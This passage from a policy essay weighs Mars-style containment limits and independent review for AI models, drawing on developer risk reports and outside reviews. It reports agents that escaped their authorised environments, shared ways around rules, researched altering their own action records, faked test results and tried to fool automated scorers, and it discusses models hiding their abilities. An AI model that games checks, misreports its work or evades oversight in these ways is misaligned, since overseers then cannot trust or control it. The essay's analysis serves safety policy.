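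Counting agent runs instead of developer-years would give far more trials, but it wouldn't solve this problem. If none of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained a release, and each was an independent trial, the rate would be below about six in a billion per run. A company whose agents ran a billion times a year could still expect up to about six releases a year. The runs also aren't independent. Agents running the same model share its weaknesses, and in July hundreds of them shared information about how to get around the rules.

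The draft also needs reviews at which someone outside the company can say no. ESA placed its reviews before each step that would be hard to undo. For AI, the equivalent steps are the first internal use of a new model, giving its agents internet access or important credentials, and offering it to the public. The review before internal use matters most, because a model can escape during internal use, and a rule that began at public deployment would not have covered most of what happened in July. A refusal would also destroy less than on a Mars mission, where a spacecraft diverted past Earth would probably lose its samples. An AI developer could keep the model in storage and try again after fixing the problem.

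A limit for AI would also need rules for when it ends. The Mars limit stops after 100 years, and a sample can leave containment earlier if scientists sterilise it or clear it. Deleting every copy of a model would be the equivalent of sterilising it. Clearing a model would mean showing that it is harmless, which depends on evidence that doesn't yet exist. A limit might also lapse once models of the same ability were freely available, because one more copy would add almost nothing. The same argument is used for samples from Phobos, which would add little to the Martian meteorites that reach Earth naturally. It is weaker for AI because developers would be releasing the comparable models themselves, and each release would make the next easier to justify.

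### What safety cases can show so far

The closest thing AI has to a mission's assurance case is a developer's risk report. Anthropic published a pilot version in October 2025, which *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), estimates a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This wording is close to the National Research Council's "low, but is not demonstrably zero" for Mars. But the Council's phrase described what would happen after a release, and engineers still had to contain the sample, whereas Anthropic's covers the whole chain of events, including containment.

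Anthropic's August 2026 report breaks its argument about misaligned models (ones with aims their developers did not intend) into eight claims and rates most of them in words. It says models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities that they keep hidden. Severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed and that affects everything a model does is "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

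Suppose, purely for illustration, that these phrases mean a 10% chance of hidden abilities, a 1% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If the three are independent, the chance that all go wrong is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

or 400 in a million. Somebody who read "very unlikely" as one in 10,000 would get four in a million. So the argument could be sound and still give no answer to whether a model meets a near-zero limit. The independence is doubtful too. A model that was good at hiding its abilities would probably also be good at hiding its aims, so the first failure makes the second more likely and harder to detect.

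METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

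That is roughly like reviewers approving a leaky container for a Mars mission because they doubted that anything in the rock could grow. The judgement about AI may well be right, but it is about harm rather than containment. It also gets weaker with each more capable model, whereas a Martian microbe would not become more capable from year to year.

A period of use without disaster is similarly weak reassurance. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against a high risk from that model, but it can't show whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

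Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that the field isn't ready for auditors to verify safety cases. It has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass it. Companies' claims are also too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wants outsiders to produce evidence instead, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and testing them.

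Some researchers want to replace such judgements with mathematics. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will produce only those outcomes, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

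A near-zero limit requires a bound of that kind. But the bound holds only within the model of the world, and a model that covered everything a general-purpose agent might do to people and institutions seems a very long way off. The method looks more promising for the software that contains an agent than for the agent itself. Engineers might prove the narrower claim that a particular program gives an agent no route to the network. Even then, somebody would have to check that the real set-up matched the one in the proof. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the testers believed their agents had no internet access, so a proof about the intended set-up would not have helped without that check.

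### Where AI differs from Martian dust

Unlike dust, a capable model might look for gaps in its containment, and it could keep trying until it found a weakness that all the barriers shared. It might also interfere with the evidence. The July investigators found that agents had researched ways to alter records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked results, all of them small tests.

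The difference rules out simply multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't rule out containment. Banks and nuclear plants specify the kind of attacker their defences must withstand and hire people to play that attacker, rather than calculating the probability that a thief will be clever. Developers could do the same with their strongest models, though the attacker in the test has to be at least as capable as the model, and that gets harder to arrange as models improve. According to Greenblatt, the agents in July also seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer much more often than to deceive people.

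The people checking an AI may also depend on it to do the checking. In July there was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the reading to OpenAI's own models. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that one of these models had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Using another company's models would make shared blind spots less likely.

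A second difference is that scientists can learn most of what they want from a Martian rock without ever letting it out, whereas an AI model that nobody outside the laboratory could use would be nearly worthless to its owner. This is a serious objection to limiting what agents do, since a useful agent needs access to email, files and websites. It matters less for the draft limit, which is about losing the ability to shut a model down. Millions of people can use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's computers, much as laboratory staff handle a sample through gloves fixed in the wall of a cabinet. However, this separation weakens each time a developer gives its agents more access.

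The objection about competition is harder to answer. If ESA turns a spacecraft away, it loses some science and some money. An AI company that pauses may lose its market to a rival with weaker safeguards. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that every leading company is under pressure to spend too little on safety because of what it would lose by falling behind.

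Anthropic's own rules illustrate the pressure. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a safety-minded company raises standards for the whole industry only if it stays at the front.

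The best reply is that a limit binding on everyone removes most of the disadvantage of obeying it. Cotra argues for uniform technical standards, including across borders, for this reason. Companies also sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to work on safety after the summer's incidents. But a shared limit on the total from all developers works only if all of them join, because a single company or government that ignored it could use up the whole allowance. A voluntary international standard can do little to prevent this, as COSPAR's lack of power over China's Mars mission shows.

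The last difference is that experts who have studied Mars samples mostly agree that a release would probably do no harm, and no similar agreement exists for AI. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance. The survey is three years old and predates the incidents described above.

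More recent statements are individual opinions. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reports that Evan Hubinger estimated a chance of over 10% that AI could kill all humans within a decade, shortly after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people, a risk that a release limit would hardly affect.

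Disagreement about harm is in one way an argument for a release limit, because people can support a limit without settling how harmful a release would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction after a release at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could both support a limit, but they would want very different numbers in it. With a limit of one release in a million years, the first person would put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, and the second at one in ten billion. An AI limit would also lack the second reassurance that biologists provide for Mars, at least for people who share Hubinger's view.

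### Parts that work without a number

Even if nobody can show that a model meets a one-in-a-million limit, several parts of the Mars system would still be useful, including an agreed upstream event. Companies could report every case of an agent leaving its authorised environment, using the same definition and denominator, long before anyone could say how likely such a case was to end in disaster. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. AI regulators have hardly begun to collect the kind of accident records that aviation regulators had for decades before they wrote their targets.

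Stopping points don't need a probability either. In a 1997 study, whose recommendations ESA's *Protecting our Planet* reproduces, the National Research Council recommended that missions sterilise a sample or leave it behind if they couldn't verify its containment on the way to Earth. An AI developer could similarly deny a new model's agents access to outside systems until somebody has confirmed that the monitoring works. The important part of the Mars rule is that missing evidence of safety counts against the mission, whereas companies in a race tend to treat missing evidence of danger as a reason to go ahead.

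OpenAI did something like this after the July attack, when it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted research access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it had a drawback that Mars planners would recognise. The investigators couldn't question the model or rerun it under different conditions, so nobody outside OpenAI could test why it had behaved as it did.

Outside review has advanced furthest. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. The review published five days later was conducted under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

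Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their overall views on risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation and limited it mainly to one week. Some of the LessWrong commenters thought an investigation on those terms shouldn't be called independent, and wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US board that investigates air crashes. The investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

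These evaluators can examine AI systems and publish their findings, but they can't stop a company's managers from going ahead despite a critical review. ESA's panel can't stop a mission alone either, but a project that misses a requirement needs a formal exception. Giving AI evaluators a veto would probably require a law. It would also require evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

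The 1997 study also recommended, without relying on a numerical limit, that later missions not relax the protections used for the first sample return without a scientific review and the agreement of an independent body. Anthropic, by contrast, updated its own thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and listed the changes in the same August report that assessed its models' risks. The new thresholds may be better than the old ones, but a company that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it can always avoid a problem by changing the threshold. Space agencies can do this too, as Isaacman's order on forward contamination showed.
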